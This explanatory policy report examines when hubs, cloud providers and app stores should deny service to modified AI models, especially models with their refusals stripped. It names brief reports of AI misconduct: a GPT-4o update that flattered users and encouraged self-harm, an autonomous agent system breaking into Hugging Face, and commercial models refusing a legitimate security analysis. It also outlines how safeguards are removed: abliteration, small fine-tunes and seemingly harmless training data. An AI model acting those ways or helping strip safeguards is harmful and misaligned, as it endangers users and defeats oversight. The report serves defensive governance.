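# Denying Hosting, App Store and API Access to Modified AI Systems

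## Modified AI systems and the services they depend on

A modified AI system is an AI model, or a product built on one, that someone other than its maker has altered after release. Most alterations are ordinary engineering. For example, a hospital might adapt a general model to its own paperwork, or a hobbyist might shrink one to fit on a laptop. Others undo the training that makes a model refuse requests for help with bombs or fraud. To reach many users, any modified system needs services from other businesses, such as a website that stores the file, a company with the computers to run it, or an app store that lists the finished app, and each of these businesses can decline. Revocation means withdrawing such a service from a system or its operator through removal, suspension, delisting or cancelled credentials. The policy question is which modified systems, if any, should have their services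 revoked.

### What there is to alter

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A later and much smaller round of training teaches the model to behave as an assistant and to refuse some requests. The refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who has the file can change them.

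With a closed model, nobody outside the company has the weights. Customers send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and the company can monitor, filter or block what passes through it. With an open-weight model, the maker publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that open-weight models help research and innovation, but warns that their safeguards are easier to remove.

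Fine-tuning, the most familiar alteration, trains a model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples and produces a new full-size file. An adapter is a small add-on file that achieves much of the same effect. For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing them all, the developer trains two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the full table, so people can trade adapters without sending the model itself.

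Compression, or quantisation, stores the same weights at lower precision. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that the models must all be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, a constraint that matters for tracing a merged model's ancestry.

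In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them. This does not require access to the first model's weights, so it also works on closed models, and the two models may have no weights in common. The term "derivative model" covers both models built from another model's weights and models trained on its outputs.

Several of these techniques, including fine-tuning and direct weight editing, can remove a model's refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, traces the use of weight editing for this purpose to 2024 research, which found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. The result is a stripped model, and one common kind is usually called "abliterated".

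A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and modify the software around them, including the standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the tools the model can use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can trivially disable any filter that came with it.

Most of this activity has nothing to do with safeguards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models. One modest example is an IBM language model with 146 derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with further general training for 16% and compressed models for 4%. Models altered two or more times account for 7% of downloads. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025)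 reports that fewer than 30% of models on the largest public repository name their parent model.

### From base model to user

Suppose a company publishes a fictional open-weight model called Alder, with eight billion weights. A hobbyist downloads it, removes its refusals and uploads the result as Alder-Free to a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. The hub has the first chance to refuse the modified model. It can reject the upload, delete the page, close the account, or require visitors to identify themselves before downloading the file. In reality, the dominant hub is Hugging Face. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when Nvidia, the chipmaker Huang runs, agreed to buy it in September. Hugging Face also runs models on its own machines and hosts small web apps built on them, and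 it could switch those services off while leaving the download available.

A second person, who has never spoken to the hobbyist, compresses Alder-Free to run on laptops and posts the copy under another account. A registry for running models at home adds the copy, which users can then install with one typed command. The hub and the registry can each refuse to host the copy if they recognise it.

An inference provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them, next loads Alder-Free and charges by the amount of text processed. The provider could have declined to load the model, and if it rents its processors, the cloud company that owns them could also object. An API gateway, which passes requests from software to many inference providers through one interface, then lists Alder-Free beside several hundred reputable models. The gateway can drop the listing or stop sending all traffic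 to that provider.

A developer who has never heard of the hobbyist picks Alder-Free from the gateway's menu because it is cheap and never refuses a request, and builds a companion chatbot on it. The gateway can cancel the developer's access key, and the app store can reject the app. If the developer repackages the chatbot as an agent (software that carries out tasks by itself), an agent marketplace can refuse to list it. These marketplaces are catalogues of agents, or of add-ons that give agents new abilities. The person who installs the app sees a friendly name and an icon, and probably doesn't know that it runs on Alder-Free.

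A user can avoid most of these services by downloading a version of the modified system that runs on a laptop and using it at home. After the download, providers have no service left to deny that user.

The real supply chain looks much like Alder's. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a 10a Labs survey of stripped models and the software that uses them, found that the people who strip models and the people who repackage them are mostly different, with an overlap of 24%. The survey also found 1,643 public code repositories for applications that use, recommend or default to such models. Of these, 43% mention one particular registry for running models at home in their documentation, and 14% mention downloading directly from the hub. Another 110 refer to the messaging service Telegram, where users with no technical skill can talk to the model as a bot. Commercial and hobby work also mix.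 One company commissioned a stripped model for its own paid service, and community accounts then repackaged it 73 times.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

On model hubs, as on social media sites, users upload material and the company decides what stays up. But Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that models are among the hardest things any platform has had to moderate, because a model both contains content and works as a tool with many possible uses.

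A model file holds real content, though it is hard to see. Language models memorise some of what they train on; researchers have shown that GPT-J, an older open model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine facts from scattered sources into something no single document contained, such as a profile of a private person. A moderator who opens the file sees only numbers, and even the training data, where a hub can get it, would not reveal everything the model can reconstruct.

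A model is a tool with no fixed use, and Gorwa and Veale set out three criteria a moderator might apply. Intended use is the easiest to check, since the uploader usually describes it. Judging by realised use means acting once the hub learns of actual misuse, which requires monitoring the world outside the hub. Judging by potential use means assessing what the model could do in anyone's hands, which requires foresight and testing that few hubs have the staff for. They compare the three to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. The choice matters for a stripped model because its description may state no purpose beyond answering questions, its actual uses are mostly invisible, and its potential uses include nearly everything its maker trained it to refuse.

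In 2022, the model hub Hugging Face worked out its response to a modified model as the case unfolded. A YouTuber had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, let the resulting bot post there about 30,000 times, and put the model on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first proposed keeping it online with more disclaimers and without the features that let visitors run it in one click. Staff later blocked access completely. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", which was true but didn't settle whether the hub should host it.

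### How many there are

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 story by the US public radio network NPR, reported over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Citing research by NCITE, a US counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, it also reported that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped of safeguards by other methods. NCITE (2026) gave a looser figure of "more than 5,000" in September, up from none in 2023. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July, counting models under three labels.

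These totals disagree partly because they count different things. Uploaders choose their own labels, and one model advertised as abliterated still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in its creator's own tests. Copies also inflate the totals. 10a Labs found 12,360 relevant repositories created between January 2024 and early March 2026, of which only 3,471 were original stripped models; 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were merges and the rest were datasets. These figures still count pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and a language model sorted the repositories without any human checking its accuracy. Even so, the growth in releases is hard to doubt. Producers released about 89 originals a month until an automated stripping tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

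Modified models appear to comply with unsafe requests much more often than unmodified ones. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) covered 8,608 repositories and tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average. 10a Labs cites a figure of 74.1% for modified models from the same research.

The 6,500 models are about 0.2% of the 3 million on Hugging Face. How much people use them is mostly unknown, because a model running on a home computer sends no usage records to anyone. The 1,643 applications give a partial picture of use. 10a Labs classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as capable of both legitimate and harmful use.

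### The case for refusal, and its limit

The strongest argument for revocation that the evidence supports is that it could make stripped models harder to use widely, even though they will continue to exist. A small number of intermediaries now make it very easy to get from a published file to mass use. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, but accounts are easy to replace, so the evidence about convenience is stronger. New applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of stripped models, and it coincided with the growth of the registry that made them easy to install. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that developers use what is easily available. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University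 of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that there is a gap between doing that and handing one to everybody.

The size of the largest models also strengthens the case for denying hosting. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each weight is stored in 4 bits. That is far more memory than a home computer has, so most people could use a stripped version only if a company agreed to run it for them.

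Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The researchers write that ending service can make a model much less accessible but cannot reliably stop people using and sharing the copies they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are released. Revocation therefore works on hosted use and future downloads, though removed models can return under other names. It works least well on small models, which are the popular ones. In the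 10a Labs survey, 41% of repositories hold models of three to eight billion weights, which run on consumer hardware.

People who have thought about this disagree less about the facts than about who should have the power to refuse. Some counter-terrorism specialists want duties along the supply chain that would require hubs, hosting companies and inference providers to look into customers who run stripped models at scale. Gorwa and Veale see the hub as a possible "regulatory access point", provided it acts carefully, fairly and proportionately. By contrast, the developer of a popular refusal-removal tool told NPR that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their position. Businesses defend modification on more commercial grounds. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with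 more than 270 signatories by August, acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" but opposes any ban on open weights. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign. A company can oppose a ban on open weights and still turn away a particular model. Hugging Face, for example, signed the letter, and its content policy prohibits models designed to break into computer systems.

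## Deciding which modifications justify refusing service

A company that wants to refuse some modified systems and serve the rest needs a rule for telling them apart. It could refuse any system that someone altered without approval. It could test systems and refuse those whose safeguards are missing, or judge them by what their makers built or advertised them to do. It could also allow the systems themselves and cut off only operators who have used them to cause harm. Each rule requires different evidence and produces different mistakes.

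Hugging Face said in a statement on moderation that it pays attention to a model's origin, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. These three factors roughly match approval, purpose and harmful use. They don't include how the model behaves when tested.

### Alteration without approval

To apply an approval rule, a company must show that a system differs from its maker's release and that nobody with the authority to do so accepted the change. The difference is a technical matter. Approval is harder to pin down, because many open-weight licences let anyone alter the model. If the licence counts as approval, the rule catches almost nobody, and most people who strip models are in the clear. If every change needs its own sign-off, the rule catches the hospital adapting a model to its paperwork and the hobbyist shrinking one to fit a laptop. (Legal definitions of modification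 are narrower than the engineering one.)

Requiring developers to approve each modification would also let them veto changes that many people want. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek's licence allowed this, but a developer that has to satisfy Chinese censors could hardly have approved the change publicly.

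A hub that refused only modified models would also miss dangerous systems that nobody has altered. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build working cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

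Approved changes can remove safeguards too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 examples. GPT-4 is a closed model, so anyone fine-tuning it has to go through OpenAI. Makers also sometimes loosen refusals on purpose. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable.

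Lack of approval is therefore weak evidence of danger. It may still be a useful reason to look at a model more closely.

### Missing safeguards

Under a safeguards rule, a company tests a model with harmful requests and refuses to serve it if it answers too many of them. The company has to prove the test result, but it doesn't need to know who altered the model or why.

One such measurement is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, created by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that helps governments and technology companies respond to terrorist use of the internet. In July, the group announced in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) that it had graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. About a third of the responses gave an attacker real assistance, meaning more help than a web search would easily provide. The models refused outright 57% of the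 time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

Two of the 27 were stripped models, community builds that anyone could download from mainstream repositories. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Those two figures are a good reason to treat stripped models differently, but a rule aimed only at modified models would leave out many of the responses that gave real assistance. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the two stripped models produced about 185 of the 2,500 responses. Even if all 185 gave real assistance, the other 25 models would still account for about 650 of the roughly 830 responses that did, and would have helped about 28% of the time. Two unmodified models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom for safety with the stripped ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu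 Dhabi, ranked safest.

This arithmetic covers test answers, not real attacks. Someone planning an attack may seek out a stripped model because it won't refuse, so stripped models could account for a larger share of the harm than of the helpful test answers.

The benchmark also has limits that matter more for a rule than for a warning. Each test consisted of one prompt in English and one answer, with no follow-up questions and no attempt to talk the model round. The prompts covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse in the group's own classification. Tech Against Terrorism treats the results as a floor for that reason. A company deciding whether to remove a particular model would have further problems:

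- An even split gives each model only about 93 responses. For a model that complies half the time, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably separate a model at 45% from one at 55%.
- The topic changes the score. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms.
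- The wording changes it too. Average compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a research purpose instead of a harmful one. With a pass mark of 30%, the typical model would pass under one wording and fail under the other.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure how good the answers are. A tiny model with its safeguards removed may agree to every request but get the chemistry wrong, while a powerful model that agrees to a tenth of requests could do far more damage. A sensible rule would consider both how often a model complies and how capable it is.

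The company must then decide whether to compare a model's score with a fixed limit or with the score of its parent, the model it was modified from. Suppose it refuses any model that complies with more than half of harmful requests. It would host a modified model whose compliance has risen from 20% to 45%, even though the safeguards have weakened, and refuse an original released at 55%. If it instead refuses any model that scores 20 points worse than its parent, it would refuse the 45% model and host the 55% one. Researchers have already scored modified image models against their base models in this way. Comparison with the parent shows the effect of the modification, but a fixed limit is closer to measuring danger. A company that cares mainly about danger should use the fixed limit and accept that it will sometimes have to refuse an original.

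Most companies can't test every model. Running ninety-odd prompts on each of the 3 million models on Hugging Face would produce around 280 million answers to grade. Hugging Face acknowledges in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that the risks of AI models need "in-depth analysis", even more than those of static content. A hub would have to choose which models to test, perhaps starting with capable ones that many people download.

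### Safeguards lost by accident

A model can fail a safeguards test even if nobody meant to weaken it. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Later work has confirmed the finding and begun to explain it. Citing that work, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that just 100 harmless examples can severely damage safeguards. Filters that look for toxic text won't flag such data because it contains none.

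Some harmless training data weakens a model's safeguards more than other harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes a study in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. The hospital's paperwork is probably full of all three. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a related 2024 result in which researchers selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and training on them weakened its safeguards. The review also covers cases in which training on one narrow task made a model misbehave much more widely.

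Providers can't assume that a model fine-tuned on harmless data is still safe, or that a developer whose model fails a safety test wanted it to fail. An attacker could also deliberately choose data that looks innocent. Fine-tuning makes safety test results less consistent, so the fine-tuned model may be harder to judge.

It is less clear how often this happens on public hubs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined real fine-tuned models from Hugging Face because organisations may reuse them without repeating the original safety training. Its main samples were small, with nine models from one Llama family and five from one Qwen family, all with one to two billion weights. The researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some stripped ones. Their sample is suited to studying the damage but not to estimating how common it is.

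Removal is a poor first response when a hospital has accidentally weakened its model's safeguards. The developer has good reason to fix the problem once told about it, and *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that developers can apply after fine-tuning without retraining the model. A hub could send the test results, set a deadline for repair and restrict downloads of the most capable models in the meantime. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose will probably ignore the request, so a failure to respond is some evidence of intent.

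### Good reasons to remove refusals

Some people remove refusals for good reasons, and security work is the clearest example. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, according to Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams published on the company's site. The providers' safeguards blocked this work because it involved giving the models large amounts of real attack material. The company turned to a Chinese open model instead, as Fortune reported in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

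Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse, but the episode is weaker evidence that they need one with its safeguards removed. Hugging Face managed with an open model that it ran itself. Makers can also offer vetted customers a more permissive version, as OpenAI does with its cybersecurity model. But such access depends on the maker's judgement of who is a defender, and a small security firm in a country the maker doesn't serve may not get it.

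Researchers also need models stripped of their refusals to study how refusal works. Some counter-terrorism specialists want every developer to try stripping its own model before releasing the weights and to publish the results. Such safety testing produces stripped models but doesn't require anyone to post them publicly.

Undoing political censorship is different because the modified model is meant for the general public. A developer can train a model to answer questions about Tiananmen Square while keeping its refusals on explosives, but removing refusals wholesale also makes it answer questions about bomb-making. A safeguards test should therefore count only answers that would help someone cause serious harm, because counting every lost refusal would make restoring a censored historical fact register as a loss of safety.

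### A prohibited purpose

Hugging Face has written the purpose rule into its content policy. The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Both clauses are about what the content is for. A very literal reading of the second might cover any good coding model that someone persuades to write a virus, but "attempts" suggests that the company meant something more deliberate.

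Hugging Face's policy also covers the potential uses of uploaded content. One clause, which ConductAtlas lists as a duty on Australian users, requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Another clause lets Hugging Face moderate models case by case, even if they break none of the listed bans. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria, process or notice requirements.

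To enforce a purpose rule, a hub has to prove what a model's developer intended. A narrow tool's function is often enough proof. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, distinguishes image models that can merely produce explicit pictures from models and web apps on Hugging Face that exist to "undress" a real person in a photograph. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to make an undressing tool.

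To judge a general model, reviewers need evidence from outside the file, such as the model's name, description and training data, and the uploader's other work. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found a model for generating videos of a real actress. Its file name didn't mention pornography, but it sat in a directory full of models clearly intended for making it. A reviewer would have had to look at the whole directory to see this.

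Whether a host removes a modified model can depend heavily on how the model is labelled. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed as stripped for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site, available to anyone who accepted its conditions. The two versions probably had similar abilities, since they came from the same original and had both lost most of their refusals. The visible differences were the advertised purpose and the conditions on access.

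The label doesn't fully explain the decision either. Other stripped models marketed for offensive security stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 whose creators say it produced working keyloggers and ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one and left the others. It may have acted on a single complaint or drawn a distinction that outsiders can't see. Either way, uploaders can't tell from this example what the rule permits, though they might infer that a blander name is safer.

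Security vocabulary makes the problem worse because "offensive security" is the ordinary professional term for attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A hub that removes every model with "offensive" in its description will remove legitimate testers' models, and criminals will learn to write "research" instead. A claim to have produced ransomware is better evidence of malicious use than the word "offensive", though some testers also simulate ransomware attacks.

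Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, denies that a stripped model has any harmful purpose. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. "That's it." He is right about the purpose, as most stripped models are general tools and many of their users are surely harmless. But a company can have a good reason to refuse a product that nobody designed for harm, for example if it gives competent help with a chemical attack to anyone who asks.

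Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose 2024 work led to abliteration, was less sure what hubs should do. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he said. He has good reason to be, because a rule based on a model's purpose lets through nearly all models stripped of their safeguards, while a rule against stripping safeguards would remove many models that do no harm.

### Harmful use by an identified operator

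Under the operator rule, a company judges the customer's conduct rather than the model. It must show that a particular customer used a system to cause harm, or seriously tried to, and that it has identified the right customer. It can then close that account and keep serving everyone else. The rule works equally well for modified and original models, which is an advantage given the benchmark results.

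A rule for refusing service depends on the company being able to see what customers do. An inference provider handles every request and could keep records of them, but a model hub usually sees only a download. Neither can see someone whose laptop runs a model with its safeguards removed, so the rule cannot be enforced against that person.

The rule also takes effect late. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which people got practical help from AI with terrorism, extremist violence or mass attacks. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. In such cases, proof of harmful use may arrive only after the attack. A provider that acts on attempted misuse can step in sooner, but it will make more mistakes. In July, for example, material from an attack that Hugging Face's own investigators were studying set off safeguards meant for attackers.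 Stolen credentials can also cause mistakes, since the account holder may be a victim.

### The triggers applied to five cases

The table applies the four triggers to typical examples. In the approval column, "unapproved" means the maker has not signed off on that particular change, even if its licence allows changes in general.

| Case | Altered without approval? | Safeguards missing? | Prohibited purpose? | Harmful use by an operator? | Reasonable response |
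|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tune | Usually unapproved | Possibly, by accident | No | Unlikely | Keep hosting; ask for repair if it fails a test |
| Compressed copy | Usually unapproved | Usually much like its parent | Same as its parent, unless relabelled | Depends on the customer | Treat it like its parent |
| Security-testing model | Depends on the maker | Yes, for cyber requests | Disputed; depends on evidence beyond the label | Only if someone attacks without permission | Serve vetted customers; act on misuse |
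| Model freed of political censorship | Almost certainly unapproved | No, if its other refusals survive | No | Unlikely | Keep hosting |
| Stripped model sold for attacks | Almost certainly unapproved | Yes | Yes | Often unknown until after an attack | Refuse |

The approval rule leads to almost the same result for the medical model and the model sold for attacks, so it can't settle either case. The safeguards test separates them better, but it might exclude the medical model and would certainly exclude the security tool. Only the purpose rule excludes the attack model without excluding the others, and it works because the seller was open about the model's purpose.

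If a hub removes a model stripped of its safeguards, it also has to remove the compressed copies, which more people can run than the full-size version. But treating compression itself as suspicious would be a mistake, because it would penalise thousands of people for making models smaller.

The table leaves out the most common difficult case, a model with its safeguards removed and no stated purpose. A company has to decide whether the missing safeguards alone justify refusing service. They probably don't for a small model that gives poor answers, where a warning or an age check may be enough. The case for refusing is much stronger for a model that can build working cyberattacks, regardless of its description. An inference provider has less excuse than a hub for serving such a model to anonymous customers, because it runs the model itself and can ask who is using it.

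A company that takes this view will eventually have to decide whether to host GLM-5.3 as Zhipu released it. If simple techniques usually get past the original's safeguards, removing those safeguards mainly saves an attacker some effort. The company could refuse the original as well, but that would be close to the restrictions on open weights that much of the industry opposes. Or it could host the original and refuse the stripped version, reasoning that even weak safeguards stop some people. This is defensible for casual misuse, but it offers little protection against a skilled attacker.

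## Establishing the authority to revoke access

A company's terms of service usually already give it the right to enforce the rule it has chosen. For a company willing to act, those terms are the strongest authority available because they require the least proof. Statutory duties can also compel an unwilling company, but each covers only a few kinds of harm. The European Union can order AI off the market, though it mostly has to go through the makers. The original model's licence provides even weaker authority. The main American proposals are still bills.

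### Platform terms

Model hubs, inference providers, gateways and app stores all require customers to accept terms, which nearly always allow the company to suspend an account or remove material. How much the company must do to justify such a step depends on how the terms are worded. Hugging Face's case-by-case clause requires very little justification.

American law adds few limits on a company's power to revoke access. The First Amendment restrains the government rather than private companies, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as the platform's own expression. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends to model weights. European law is stricter, mainly in requiring the company to give reasons and hear complaints.

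A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. The hub that hosts Alder-Free has a contract with the hobbyist who uploaded it, but can't use that contract against the registry that offers a compressed copy or the developer of the companion chatbot. A cloud company can extend its reach a little by requiring its customers to impose the same terms on their own customers, and then dropping an inference provider that doesn't. Otherwise, removing the model completely takes a separate decision by every company involved.

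### Duties on hubs, suppliers and stores

Australian law explicitly covers model hubs. The online safety standard that the Australian Government (2024) made in June 2024 defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that makes machine learning models available and lets users upload them. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the standard came into force on 22 December 2024. It also applies to foreign services, so far as people in Australia use them.

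Under the standard, a hub's terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that anyone will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, which includes instructions for a terrorist act. The terms must also let the hub suspend or remove a model that someone has used in this way, or close the account. If the hub learns that an uploader has broken the risk-reduction term, it must enforce its rights "in an appropriate way", and in court it has to produce the evidence that it did. If it learns that someone has used a hosted model to generate such material, it must act even if nobody broke the terms.

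The duty on uploaders could apply to a stripped model before anyone misuses it. A person who removes a model's refusals about bomb-making and posts the result for anyone to download has increased the risk that the term requires uploaders to minimise. A hub that knows this seems obliged to act. This strict reading depends heavily on the meaning of "appropriate", and there is little sign that hubs have adopted it, since the number of stripped models on Hugging Face kept growing in 2026.

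Hugging Face changed its terms after pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety commissioner. eSafety said that Australians had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that the new terms required all account holders to reduce risk, though ConductAtlas lists this as a duty for Australian users. If Hugging Face ignores a breach, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

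The standard has large gaps. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) records that the regulator dropped several duties for hubs, including one on staffing their safety work, after feedback that some obligations were disproportionate and infeasible. The duty to act on a misused model doesn't cover models that people use to break into computers. Services that supply models for businesses to build into their own products are in the lightest tier, so an inference provider may have lighter duties than a hub even though it runs the model and handles every request.

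Its effects also stop at the national border. An Australian regulator can't demand much more than a service's withdrawal from Australia. After an official warning in September 2025, a British company withdrew three popular "undressing" services from the country, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue a company that knowingly helps a deepfake pornography service to operate. The company might be a cloud company, a payment firm or an inference provider. If it receives adequate evidence that a customer runs such a service and is still supplying that customer after 30 days, the law presumes that it knew.

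AB 621 is a statutory purpose rule. It applies to services that exist mainly to make sexual deepfakes, so a general stripped model would fall outside it even if some people used it to make them. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act deals less directly with models. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours of a notice.

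Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch a public generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. App stores help enforce these rules. In the month they took effect, Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that they lacked the required permits. Since September 2025, labelling rules have also required stores to ask whether an app generates content and to check its labelling documents.

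A Chinese store therefore has to establish only that the registration is missing, not that the model is dangerous or even that someone altered it. This makes enforcement easy, but the security assessment also covers political content, so the version of DeepSeek-R1 from which Perplexity removed censorship would have no realistic chance of passing.

### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

Most duties under the EU's AI Act fall on a system's or model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Someone who modifies AI can also become a provider, under rules that differ for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

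High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. Someone who modifies one becomes its provider if the change is "substantial", meaning that the maker didn't plan for it in the original assessment and that it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Someone who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use also becomes its provider. A hospital that adapts a general model to its paperwork probably wouldn't become a provider under this rule, but it could if it started using the model for triage. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them to as late as December 2027, so anyone relying on the definition needs to check which date applies.

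For general-purpose models, the Commission set out its test in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

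If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to outsiders. A maker's own later changes never create a new model, and an outsider who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification.

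Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the threshold. If Alder's maker trained its eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, at roughly six operations per weight per token. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the hobbyist removed Alder's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, that took about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Editing the weights directly can take even fewer.

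The same is true of far more dangerous models. In a report on Chinese AI with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars. A compute threshold is based on how much computing a modification used, and removing safeguards uses very little.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to spare most people who fine-tune models from a provider's duties. That makes sense for the hospital, but it also spares the hobbyist. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification adds or amplifies risk. A stripped model would probably fail that assessment. Until the Commission adopts something similar, its best argument would be that the one-third figure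 is only indicative and that stripping a very capable model significantly changes that model's systemic risk.

Hacker and Holweg also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. A company that sells a model stripped of its safeguards could then have to compensate people the model injures. A hobbyist who gives one away would probably not be liable, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

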